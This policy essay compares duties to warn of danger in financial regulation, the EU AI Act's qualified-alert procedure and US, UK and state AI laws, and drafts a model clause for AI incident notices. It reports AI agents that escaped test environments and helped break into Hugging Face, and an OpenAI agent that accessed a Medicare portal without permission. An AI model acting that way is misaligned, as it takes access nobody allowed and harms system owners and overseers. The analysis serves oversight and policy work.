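The Financial Policy Committee is part of the Bank of England and took its present legal form in 2013. The Bank's governor chairs it, and its other members include the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), outside experts and a Treasury official who cannot vote. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, as amended, the committee must publish a report on financial stability twice a year.

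The committee can make recommendations to anyone. It can also direct the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers. The table compares these powers with those of the American Council.

| Statement | Recipient | Duty of the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| US recommendation in the annual report | Regulators or Congress | None |
| US formal recommendation on a financial activity | The responsible regulator | Adopt the rules, or explain in writing within 90 days |
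| UK ordinary recommendation | Anyone | None |
| UK "comply or explain" recommendation | FCA or PRA | Act, or give the committee reasons |
| UK direction | FCA or PRA | Comply |

The committee can direct regulators only on measures that the Treasury has listed in an order and Parliament has approved, such as limits on the size of mortgages relative to home values. It cannot direct a regulator to act against one named company. In 2015 the committee directed the PRA to set a minimum ratio of banks' capital to their total assets.

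These limits are sensible because the measures can have large political effects. A cap on mortgages may prevent a crisis, but it also stops some people from buying a home. In Britain, elected politicians decide which measures the committee may impose, and the committee decides when to impose them.

### Pension funds and the crisis of September 2022

Many British pension schemes use "liability-driven investment", which typically means borrowing to buy government bonds, known as gilts. Gilts rise and fall in value with the estimated cost of the pensions the schemes have promised, but the borrowing makes the strategy dangerous.

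Suppose a fund has £100 million of its own and borrows £200 million to buy £300 million of gilts. If interest rates on long-term gilts rise by one percentage point, their price might fall by 20%. The gilts are then worth £240 million, and the fund has £40 million left after subtracting its debt, so a second fall of 20% would wipe it out. Its lenders ask for more security. If the fund cannot find the cash, it must sell gilts, which pushes their price down further and puts other funds in the same position.

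In 2018 the Financial Policy Committee discussed the risks of pension funds' leveraged investments. In September 2022 a new government announced a large package of tax cuts and spending, gilt prices fell sharply, and many funds had to sell at once. The Bank of England bought gilts to stop the spiral of forced sales and falling prices. FSOC thought the purchases had helped to limit the effects abroad, including in American markets.

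The committee had seen the weakness four years earlier, but the Pensions Regulator oversaw the schemes, and the committee can direct only two other bodies. It could make a recommendation, but the regulator would not have had to follow it or explain why not. In March 2023, after the crisis, the committee recommended that the regulator require these funds to be able to withstand a rise in gilt rates of about 2.5 percentage points.

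The gap in the committee's powers is only part of the explanation. The price fall was unusually fast, and if the committee had demanded protection against such a fall in 2018, it would have had to justify a costly rule to guard against an event with no recent precedent. It could still have made its recommendation that year, because the law did not require it to wait for a crisis.

### Warnings that can cause a run

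A warning about a bank can make the bank fail, whereas a tornado warning does not make a tornado more likely. For example, a bank might owe its depositors $92 billion and have $20 billion in cash, plus bonds that will repay $80 billion if it keeps them but would sell for only $70 billion today. If the depositors leave their money in the bank, it can repay them all in time. If they all ask for it now, the bank can raise only $90 billion, and the last to ask will not be repaid in full. Each depositor who expects the others to withdraw therefore has good reason to withdraw first.

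Silicon Valley Bank caused such a run with an accurate announcement. On 8 March 2023 it disclosed that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed new capital. The next day its customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the day after. Most of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money quickly.

The simple cost-loss rule assumes that a warning does not affect the probability of the event. To drop that assumption, let p be the probability that a bank fails without a public warning and q the probability that it fails with one. Let L be the loss from an unexpected failure and M the smaller loss if people have had time to prepare. A public warning reduces the average loss only when

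q × M < p × L.

Suppose a bank's failure would cost $10 billion without a public warning and $6 billion with one. If the warning raises the probability of failure from 10% to 50%, the average loss rises from $1 billion to $3 billion. But if the bank already has a 90% chance of failing and the warning makes failure certain, the average loss falls from $9 billion to $6 billion.

A confidential warning to the supervisor may work better in the first case. If the supervisor makes the bank raise capital at a cost of $200 million, and this cuts the probability of failure to 4%, the average total cost is $600 million. If nobody acts on the warning, the average cost remains $1 billion, and the public doesn't know there was a warning.

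US and UK rules both protect some information from disclosure. The U.S. Code requires the Financial Stability Oversight Council and its member agencies to keep the data they receive under the Dodd-Frank Act confidential. Under its early guidance, the Council kept the names of companies it was considering for Federal Reserve supervision secret until it made a final decision. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee must publish a record of each meeting within six weeks, but may leave out information if publishing it would be against the public interest.

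These rules push public warnings towards general descriptions of whole markets, which are unlikely to start a run on a particular bank but give its managers little reason to change anything. The rules can also give officials an excuse to keep quiet about a danger they have handled badly.

### Growth, budget cuts and AI

What the American Council considers a threat changes with its chair. In 2019, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin considered climate change outside the Council's remit, but his successor, Janet Yellen, treated it as a major concern. In September 2025, under Scott Bessent, the Council disbanded its two climate committees. It also announced a review of its guidance on supervising non-bank companies and of its framework for analysing risks.

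In the FSOC report of December 2025, Bessent noted that the Dodd-Frank Act does not define "financial stability". He argued that financial stability also depends on economic growth and economic security, and that the Council should consider whether regulation was holding back growth. *US Treasury's Bessent to seek deregulatory overhaul of risk council* (Roland, 2025) described this as a change from monitoring risks to promoting growth. Bessent's letter was less drastic, calling it important but insufficient to monitor weaknesses. Still, as chair, he had substantially changed the Council's priorities without an amendment to the statute.

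The new report makes recommendations on four main areas of concern: the market for US government debt, cyber risk, bank regulation and AI. It lists other sectors separately for monitoring. This partly answers the complaint that the Council gave everything equal weight, although the signed statement still has the old wording. Bessent (2026), in *Statement of Secretary Scott K. H. Bessent*, presented the report to the Senate Banking Committee on 5 February and thanked the members for advancing "the President’s bold vision for a better America".

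The Office of Financial Research has faced larger changes. The Treasury proposed cutting its staff from 196 in fiscal year 2025 to 72 in 2026. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that would have limited yearly funding for the Office and the Council together to about $16 million, compared with estimated spending of $136 million. The final law left out this limit. According to the Congressional Research Service, other agencies and academics could replace much of the Office's research, but some of its data on short-term lending would be harder to replace.

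The Council planned a working group for 2026 to look for ways AI could make the financial system more resilient, while monitoring the risks. The group would also ask companies which regulations were hindering responsible use of AI. The Council set this agenda several months before the European Board rated cyber risk as severe because of new AI models.

The British committee had published its own assessment in April 2025. It was concerned that banks might rely on the same few AI models and suppliers, that automated traders might react to a shock in the same way, and that AI could help cyberattackers. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, gave his August 2026 warning about frontier AI in his other role as head of the Financial Stability Board.

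## What the law requires of public AI bodies today

Financial committees in Europe, Britain and the United States have written about AI, but under laws that legislators passed with banks in mind. The laws written for AI mostly require companies to report to the state, and contain much less about what the state must then do. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a duty to warn. It gives a panel of scientists a formal procedure for raising an alarm about a particular model, but does not require the panel to use it.

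### The qualified alert

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the scientific panel that advises the Office "may" send it a qualified alert, a formal notice of a suspected risk. The panel needs reason to suspect that a model either "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the AI Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk, whose developer has extra obligations.

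The Act presumes that a model meets the second condition if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel does not have to act when a model passes this figure, whereas an American water utility must act when its samples exceed the lead limit.

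"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, which suits a warning because the panel would often have to act before anyone could be sure. "Concrete identifiable risk" is harder to meet. A general concern that AI capabilities could outpace human oversight, like the one in the British institute's letter of November 2026, would probably not qualify.

The European Commission lists alerting the AI Office to systemic risks among the panel's "core responsibilities", but Article 90 leaves its members to decide whether to send each alert. They would not breach the article if they suspected a serious danger and chose not to send one.

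### Sixty part-time experts

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. The members, most of them academics, include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI. They nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair.

The AI Act protects the experts on its scientific panel from pressure much as the 2010 regulation protects members of the European Systemic Risk Board. The experts may not seek or take instructions from anyone, and they must publish a declaration of their interests. They may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

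The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the detailed rules, allows any panel members to begin preparing an alert on their own initiative, so the AI Office cannot keep a subject off the panel's agenda by not asking about it. But the regulation provides a fee only for tasks the Office has requested, so an expert who spends several weeks preparing an unrequested alert would apparently do so unpaid.

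### Thirty-one votes

At least half the members plus one, or 31 out of 60, must approve an alert. The regulation's stated reason is the possible consequences for the company concerned. Because the threshold is based on all members, not only those who vote, failing to vote because of illness, other work or indecision has the same effect as voting against. If 45 members vote, 31 of them, or 69%, must approve the alert.

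The panel could make alerts easier to send by using a "silence procedure", which its rules of procedure may allow. A proposal then normally passes unless someone objects before a deadline, so an absent member would help an alert pass instead of blocking it. However, the panel can adopt its rules only on a proposal from its secretariat and with the secretariat's agreement. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre jointly provide that secretariat, so the AI Office, which receives the alerts, has a say in how easily the panel can send them.

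Panel members also need evidence, and developers hold much of it. The panel cannot itself demand documents from a company, but it can ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand them. The regulation treats these requests differently from alerts.

| | Request for a company's documents | Qualified alert |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | A rapporteur, the member appointed to lead a task | Any member |
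| Support needed | One third of members (20 of 60) | A majority of members (31 of 60) |
| Time for the AI Office to decide | Two weeks | Two weeks |
| If the Office refuses to act | It must give the panel its reasons | It must close the alert |
| What member states' representatives learn | Regular reports on requests and decisions | Notice before the Office takes a measure |

Under one article of the regulation, the Commission appoints the panel's rapporteurs after consulting the chair, but another article refers to the secretariat appointing them. A member who starts an alert alone may therefore be unable to request the documents that would support it until the Commission or the secretariat appoints her as a rapporteur.

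If the Office grants a request, only the rapporteur and two contributors may see what the company provides. An alert based on those documents would need 31 votes, at least 28 of them from members who had not read the documents. The three who had could try to persuade the others without revealing anything confidential, but this would be hardest for the most sensitive findings. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, and a description of a dangerous capability could help criminals. But the rule could let more members read the documents under the same confidentiality obligations, which all 60 have already accepted.

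A hearing is a more open way to collect evidence for an alert. If at least three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise one with outside experts or companies. The secretariat must publish the list of participants and the conclusions.

### Two weeks to act or close

An alert must describe the relevant facts, explain the panel's reasons and name a contact at the company. The panel sends it through a secure system and can later correct or withdraw it.

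The AI Office then has two weeks from the day the alert is "complete" to decide whether to use its powers, which range from requesting documents to evaluating the model and requiring the company to take measures. If it decides to use none of them, it must close the alert. This deadline is firmer than any the European Systemic Risk Board can impose, but the Office may ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the information arrives.

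Suppose the panel sends an alert on day 0 and the Office asks a further question on day 13. If the experts need two weeks to answer, the alert becomes complete on day 27, and the Office has until day 41. The regulation does not limit how many such questions the Office can ask. Governments can postpone reporting an outbreak to the World Health Organization in a similar way.

A request for documents counts as a measure, so the Office could also meet the two-week deadline by sending the company a letter on day 14, even if the danger called for faster action. A request may often be the right response, because the Office will usually need the company's account before it can judge the risk. But the deadline applies only to the Office's first step, and the regulation sets no date by which anyone must reduce the danger.

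The regulation does not require the Office to explain why it has closed an alert. This omission is odd, because the Office must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for documents, which is a less serious matter. As a result, 31 experts could identify a concrete risk to the EU and, two weeks later, receive only a notice that the Office has closed the file. The Office must inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit, before taking a measure in response to an alert, but neither the Act's article on alerts nor the regulation requires it to tell the Board about a closure. Denmark's rules on financial warnings would require a reply.

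Neither text expressly requires anyone to publish an alert. The regulation lists what the secretariat must put on its website, including the panel's opinions and recommendations, unless these would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests, but the list does not mention alerts or closures. The drafters could easily have included alerts if they had wanted to, though somebody could argue that an alert is a kind of opinion, or rely on the regulation's general statement that the panel works "in a transparent manner". Members who disclose confidential information can lose their posts, so an expert whose alert the Office has closed would have to be very careful about criticising the decision in public.

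### The panel's first six months

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. According to Bertuzzi (2025), the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during that year. But it did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten months.

No alert had become public by late November 2026. None appears in the Commission's accounts of the panel's work or in Uuk's (2026) summary of recent enforcement in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The panel may still have sent one, because an alert can remain confidential, as the European Systemic Risk Board's warnings can.

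During tests earlier in the year, more than 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's models helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic reported similar events, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting on these incidents with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Its members then contributed questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic, as the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes. The Office sent the questions on 6 November, asking about every case in which a model had escaped its test environment, whether the EU had been affected, and what the companies had changed since.

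An alert would have added little here, because the AI Office already knew about the incidents, was willing to act, and can use its powers without one. It had sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, less than a month after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Alerts will matter more if the panel notices something the Office has missed or would prefer to leave alone, which has not yet happened in public.

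The Office may also lack authority over models still being tested, which include some of the most important cases. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the AI Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. No court has settled the question. On either view, the panel might suspect that an unreleased model was dangerous, but the Office could not intervene until the model had escaped or its developer had released it.

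### Who must report to whom in the EU

The AI Act does require developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had made such reports. She added that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press, partly because the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Developers cannot report an incident until somebody notices it, and the lead rule has the same weakness.

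The Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, those used where errors can do serious harm, place a duty on the state. The company must report a serious incident to the national authority, which must take appropriate measures within seven days, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. The authority must also notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not it has acted, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*.

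This wording is as strict as the Japanese rule that requires a prefecture to pass an emergency warning on to mayors. But in Japan the warning goes on to reach residents, while here the information stops at the Commission. The duty also applies only after harm has happened, so it can help prevent a second accident but not the first. And it covers the use of AI systems in particular settings, so it does not require anyone to report that tests of a new frontier model have revealed a dangerous ability.

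### Britain: a list that leaves out the institute

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Ministers set up the AI Security Institute within a government department, and the institute has no statute of its own that could oblige it to warn. Any such duty would have to come from a more general law.

The most obvious candidate is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which organises the country's preparations for emergencies. It applies to the bodies listed in a schedule at the end of the Act. Bodies in the first category, such as local councils, the emergency services and the Environment Agency, must maintain arrangements to warn, inform and advise the public if an emergency is likely to occur or has occurred.

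The Act's definition of an emergency is wide enough to include some dangers from AI. It covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare in a place in the United Kingdom, including by disrupting communications or supplies of money, food, water or energy. An AI-assisted attack on the payment system, like the ones that worried the European Systemic Risk Board, could qualify.

The duty requires a council to have arrangements for warning people, such as a plan, staff and a means of reaching residents, but it sets no probability threshold at which the council must use them. It applies only to an emergency that would seriously obstruct the council's own work, or that the council would want to deal with but could not without redeploying staff or finding more resources.

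Regulations made under the Act add that these bodies must have regard to the importance of not alarming the public unnecessarily. "Have regard to" means officials must consider the point, but it does not forbid a warning that may turn out to be false. Under the cost-loss rule, a warning can be justified even if it has only a small chance of being right. Whether it alarms people "unnecessarily" should depend on what officials knew when they issued it, but a cautious official might read "unnecessarily" differently and wait until she is sure.

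The AI Security Institute is not on the list. A minister can add a body by order, which would be much quicker than passing a new Act, but both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft first. The institute is part of a department and not a separate legal body. This need not be an obstacle, because the list already names the Secretary of State in relation to maritime and coastal emergencies, and a similar entry could cover emergencies that involve AI.

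Adding the institute would be of limited help. The Act was designed for bodies that respond to emergencies in particular places, and the institute has no ambulances or local offices. It would have to make arrangements for warning the public, but it might still decide that a worrying test result did not make an emergency "likely". The order would not require developers to show the institute their models, so a developer that disliked the prospect of public warnings could stop cooperating.

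The European Convention on Human Rights also binds Britain. If officials knew that an AI system posed a real threat to people's lives and did nothing, victims could rely on the reasoning in the Russian mudslide case, but only after the harm had happened.

### The United States: a center that Congress did not create

The American institute also began as a decision of the executive branch. An agency of this kind can publish its findings if its superiors agree, and those superiors can change its aims without a vote in Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte has planned a bill to establish the institute permanently.

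Making the center permanent would not by itself create a duty to warn. A bill that required it to evaluate models and advise the government would give it a function as general as the Weather Service's, but the center would lack that agency's long professional practice.

If the center found a serious danger and did not warn the public, people harmed by it would face much the same obstacle as the Flint plaintiffs did with their claim about warnings. After the Flint ruling, a lawyer advising the center might conclude that it was safest to publish as little as possible.

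### State reporting laws

Some American states have gone further than Congress, mainly by placing duties on developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

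The Act defines these incidents narrowly. They include the theft of a model, or the loss of control over one, if it results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. An escape like the attack on Hugging Face would count as a loss of control only if somebody was hurt. It might count as deception, depending on what the agents did to their own developer's controls and how dangerous it appeared.

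The Office of Emergency Services coordinates California's response to wildfires and earthquakes, so it already has the contacts to spread a warning. The Act requires it to review developers' reports. It may, but does not have to, pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Outsiders cannot get the reports through the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office must produce an annual summary that combines the reports and removes names.

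An annual summary can help legislators see whether incidents are becoming more common, but it comes too late to protect anyone from a particular incident. California's law requires companies to report incidents to an emergency agency, which can then choose whether to warn the public. The law has no equivalent of the federal lead rule's backup duty to warn.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline. Once it applies, large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. A company can therefore delay the start of the 72 hours by taking longer to decide whether an event meets the definition. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports. The department is experienced in supervising banks and insurers, whose weaknesses regulators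 often handle in private, so it may be good at obtaining information from companies but less inclined to issue a public warning when the Act leaves that decision to it.

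## Features an AI warning law could copy

Older warning duties, unlike most AI laws, bind officials as well as companies, though in very different ways.

| Duty | Trigger | Addressee | Deadline | Publicity | Duty to respond | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US storm warnings | The agency's own thresholds | The public | None | Public | None | Yearly performance figures, audits |
| Japanese emergency warnings | Criteria the agency sets and publishes | Listed bodies, then mayors and residents | "Immediately" | Public | Prefectures, mayors and NHK pass it on | No penalty |
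| States' outbreak reports | Two of four questions, or one of four diseases | WHO | 24 hours from assessment | Confidential at first | WHO offers help | No penalty |
| WHO emergency declarations | The Director-General's judgement | All states | None | Public | Reasons for stricter border measures | All states see the committee's advice |
| US lead notices | More than 10% of samples above a fixed level | Customers, the state, the EPA | 24 hours from knowledge | Public | The EPA warns if nobody else has | Fines for the utility, none for the EPA |
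| European Systemic Risk Board warnings | A majority's judgement that a risk is significant | EU and national authorities | None | Needs two-thirds of votes | None | Yearly hearing in the European Parliament |
| US financial-stability report | The calendar | Congress | Yearly | Public | None | Signed statements, testimony |
| UK financial-stability report | The calendar | The public | Twice a year | Public | Only for directions and "comply or explain" recommendations | Published meeting records |

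None of these laws punishes a public body for failing to warn. Only the lead rule sets a fine, which applies just to utilities. Prosecutors in Italy and Spain have pursued individual officials, but under general criminal law, which doesn't specify in advance what triggers a duty to warn or how soon the warning must be issued.

The two duties with a deadline in hours both concern something that has already happened, an outbreak or a bad set of test results. Officials who must judge a future danger usually either have no fixed deadline or report on a set date. An AI institute would have to deal with both kinds of danger. It might have to warn that an agent has broken into a hospital's computers, or use a test result to forecast what next year's models could do. A single deadline would probably be too slow for the break-in or too strict for the forecast.

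### A deadline that runs from knowledge

A water utility has 24 hours to give warning after it learns of a bad test result. An AI law could give a developer 72 hours to do the same, starting when any of its staff has reason to believe that a model has entered someone else's system without permission. "Reason to believe" matters because, if the deadline started only after an assessment, the developer could delay its warning by continuing to assess the incident. Governments can postpone outbreak reports this way, and New York's AI law lets a company do much the same.

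Any deadline of this kind rewards ignorance, because it never starts to run for a company that never reads its test records. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) raised a related problem in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*: a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

Starting the clock at the event would remove that incentive, but it would also punish careful companies for breaches that nobody could have found in time. A better law would copy the deadline and add a duty to look for problems, just as the lead rules require utilities to take samples.

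### A fallback notifier

Under the lead rule, the EPA must warn the public if neither the utility nor the state has done so. An AI institute could have the same duty. If it learned that a model had broken into a hospital's computers, it would have to tell the hospital unless it had confirmed that the developer had already done so. The hospital would then not depend entirely on the developer, which has the most to lose from the news, for a warning.

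However, the institute can pass on only what it knows, and it learns much of that from developers, who may stop granting access if they expect it to pass on bad news. Suppose an institute would warn about 70% of the dangers it found if it had only a power to warn, and 100% if it had a duty. If it has access to ten developers whose models are equally likely to be dangerous, the duty increases the number of warnings only if more than seven of them keep cooperating. In general, a duty leads to more warnings only if the share of developers that keep cooperating exceeds the share of dangers that officials would have warned about anyway.

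This objection is serious in Britain, where access is voluntary. It is much weaker where the law gives the institute a right of access, so a legislature that creates the duty should also create that right. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October 2026 that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents. Their support is encouraging, but it was easy to offer a few weeks after a scandal, and neither company endorsed a duty on the government to warn other people.

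### A written reply

In Denmark, the recipient of a financial warning must answer it within three months. Under such a rule, the Prime Minister would have until February 2027 to answer the British institute's letter of November 2026. A week or two would be better for a danger from a particular model. The recipient should state whether it accepts the finding, what it will do and by when.

A required reply takes little effort to write and leaves a record, even if the reply is empty. If a disaster follows, a minister who ignored the warning cannot claim that nobody had asked him to decide. The rule requiring a reply is worth copying for warnings to a named company or public body, but it is useless for warnings to the whole population.

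### A graded scale that begins in confidence

Denmark's financial council can issue a mild observation before a warning, and WHO can keep a government's first report of an outbreak confidential. An AI institute could combine these ideas by first notifying only people who can reduce the danger and then warning the public.

The cost-loss rule supports having more than one level of warning. Suppose a breach would cost an agency £40 million. Checking its systems costs £20,000 and would prevent a quarter of that loss on average, so the check is worthwhile once the probability of a breach passes 0.2%. Taking the service offline costs £2 million and would prevent the whole loss, so it is better than doing nothing only if that probability is above 5%. With a single level of warning, officials might wait until the probability reached 5% before asking anyone to check.

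A confidential level also answers the objection that warnings help attackers, because the owner can repair a flaw before criminals hear of it. But a minister could try to protect a favoured company by keeping every warning about it at this lowest level, and nobody outside would know. The law should therefore set a deadline for publication. Ninety days would match the time software makers often have to prepare a patch, and only an independent reviewer should be able to extend it.

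### A signature, and testimony without clearance

The American financial regulators' joint statement shows that a signature means little when everyone can sign the same text. A more useful rule would require the director of an AI institute to sign each warning, and each refusal to issue a warning her staff had proposed, giving her reasons and a probability. If she gave 20 warnings a probability of 10% each and two of the events happened, her estimates would look sound, even though 18 of the warnings were false alarms.

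A director who fears being blamed for failing to warn could still warn too often. Recording the probability reduces this problem, because she has some defence if she wrote "3%", stayed silent, and the event then happened. It can't remove the problem, since the public may not care what she wrote.

The signature also makes it harder for a minister to use a warning against a company he dislikes, because the director must put her own name to the evidence. A minister could also suppress a warning. The director of the US Office of Financial Research can testify to Congress without clearance, and the head of an AI institute could have the same right.

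An unelected official could use this right to exaggerate dangers and ask for a bigger budget, but she would only be speaking, and ministers and companies could answer her. A more practical problem is that the right is worth little if ministers can dismiss her for using it or if legislators rarely invite her, as happened in the United States. The law should therefore schedule the hearing and limit the grounds for dismissal.

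### Published reviews after failures

American inspectors general published detailed timelines of the failures in Flint and Kerr County. An AI law could require an independent reviewer to do the same within six months of a serious incident that happened without a warning. Staff who expect publication may speak less openly and write less down. The reviewer could reduce this risk by leaving out junior employees' names, and could also omit technical details that would help an attacker.

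In November 2026, by contrast, the Australian government published the 18 recommendations of a rapid review but withheld the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on an anonymous website that tracks such incidents. A group of agencies had carried out the review after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website.

The public learned what had happened inside the government only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents. On 23 November, the responsible minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from them.

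### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an experimental model a research task about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had difficulty finding the figures, and early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in California) it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and opened non-public files. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reported that the portal holds aggregate figures and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims. OpenAI also found unauthorised activity at three other Australian agencies.

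OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the email at 2:12 p.m. the next day. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency) and took the portal offline at 6 p.m.

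On the afternoon of 19 September, nine days after the email, a member of the minister's staff asked whether Services Australia had told Australia's AI Safety Institute about the breach, "as we will get asked when they were advised", Information Age reported. The agency had not, and the institute and the Prime Minister's office heard later that day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

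### A model clause

The clause below combines these features. "Institute" means the national AI institute.

1. **Notice.** A developer must notify the Institute and the system's owner within 72 hours after any of its staff has reason to believe that its model has entered or changed another person's computer system without permission. It must correct any error in the notice within 24 hours of discovering it.
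2. **Warning.** Within 24 hours of learning of such an event from any source, the Institute must warn the owner, the minister and anyone else it can identify who is able to reduce the danger, and confirm that they have received the warning. If its own tests give it reason to believe that a model poses a serious risk to life or essential services, it must warn the developer, the minister and those people within 14 days.
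3. **Signature.** The Director must sign every warning, and every refusal to issue one that staff have proposed, with reasons and an estimate of probability.
4. **Reply.** A developer or public body that receives a warning must state in writing within seven days what it will do, or why it will do nothing.
5. **Publication.** The Institute must publish the warning and any reply within seven days after the owner has removed the danger, and in any case within 90 days of the warning, unless an independent reviewer allows more time.
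6. **Testimony and review.** The Director must testify to Parliament every year, and nobody may require her to submit the testimony for approval. An independent reviewer must publish a report within six months of any serious incident that no warning preceded.

A real statute would also need penalties, a right of access to models, protection for the Director against dismissal, and a way to enforce the first subsection against foreign companies.

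The table applies the clause to the breach, assuming that OpenAI first had reason to believe in it on 12 August.

| Delay | Actual length | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI recorded it | 54 days | 54 days |
| Record until notice | 29 days | At most 3 days (subsection 1) |
| Notice until somebody at Services Australia read it | 35½ hours | At most 24 hours (subsection 2) |
| Reading until the portal went offline | About 4 days | About 4 days |
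| Portal offline until public announcement | About 9 days | At most 7 days (subsection 5) |

OpenAI would have had to give notice by 15 August, and the Institute would have had to reach Services Australia by the next day. If the agency had then worked at the same speed, it would have taken the portal offline on about 20 August. The public would then have known by 27 August, four weeks earlier than it did but still 69 days after the breach.

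The clause would also have brought the warning to the government's AI specialists and a minister within a day of OpenAI's notice. They might have helped Services Australia, though its staff would still have needed time to confirm the weakness.

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company needs time to establish exactly what an agent did, but Services Australia could have started checking its portal as soon as it knew the portal might be exposed. The extra weeks also did not make the notice reliable. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. By the end of the month, OpenAI was saying that the model had accessed credentials, Anews reported. By then, an official briefing for the minister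 had repeated the original assurance. An early notice with a duty to correct it would have served the agency better.

Several of the features would not have made the response faster. The fallback notifier could not have acted in August, when apparently only OpenAI knew of the breach. A seven-day reply deadline would not have hurried Services Australia, which took the portal offline within six days of the email. The Director's signature and testimony could not have sped up a warning about an event she did not know about. A compulsory review would have come months later, but it would have given the public the findings the government withheld.

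A deadline that starts when the developer learns of a problem could not have shortened the longest delay, the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. Also requiring developers to examine the records of agents' tests within 14 days might have saved another 40 days. That would be a demanding rule for a company with billions of runs, which would have to rely on automated checks that could miss things. The owner of a system can also look for intruders. Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

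The trigger for a notice matters as much as the deadlines. Services Australia rated the incident's impact as "low", so a rule limited to serious harm would probably not have applied. Subsection 1 instead applies when a model enters a system without permission, which is easier to establish than whether the harm was serious. However, the Institute would receive many notices about trivial events and would need staff to sort them.

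Even this trigger leaves gaps. In another 2026 case, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The EU's code of practice for AI developers sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observed that the incident did not fit neatly into either category. The model clause might not cover it either, because many wikis let anyone write on them.

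### Proposals since 2024

When companies' reports to governments were still largely voluntary, Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers report on how they build and use their models, on risks and harms, and on safeguards. Only governments would see the information on building and use, which contains many of the trade secrets. Independent experts would see the rest, as would other developers that contributed reports of their own. The proposal included near misses and dangerous abilities found in tests, so it was broad enough to cover the Medicare breach.

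The paper gives as much attention to why companies might stay quiet as to what they should report. They may fear lawsuits, bad publicity or competitors that don't report. The paper, three of whose authors did the work at Google DeepMind, suggests hiding developers' identities from one another and having companies pay a deposit that they would get back if they took part in good faith. If reporting became compulsory, the law could protect companies from liability arising from their reports and punish false ones. The paper doesn't settle whether reports should be due a set number of days before or after a model's release, or when the model reaches a certain level of capability or risk.

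California and New York partly answered that question in 2025 by setting deadlines, but California's trigger is much narrower. The Medicare breach would probably not count as a loss of control under California's law, because nobody was hurt.

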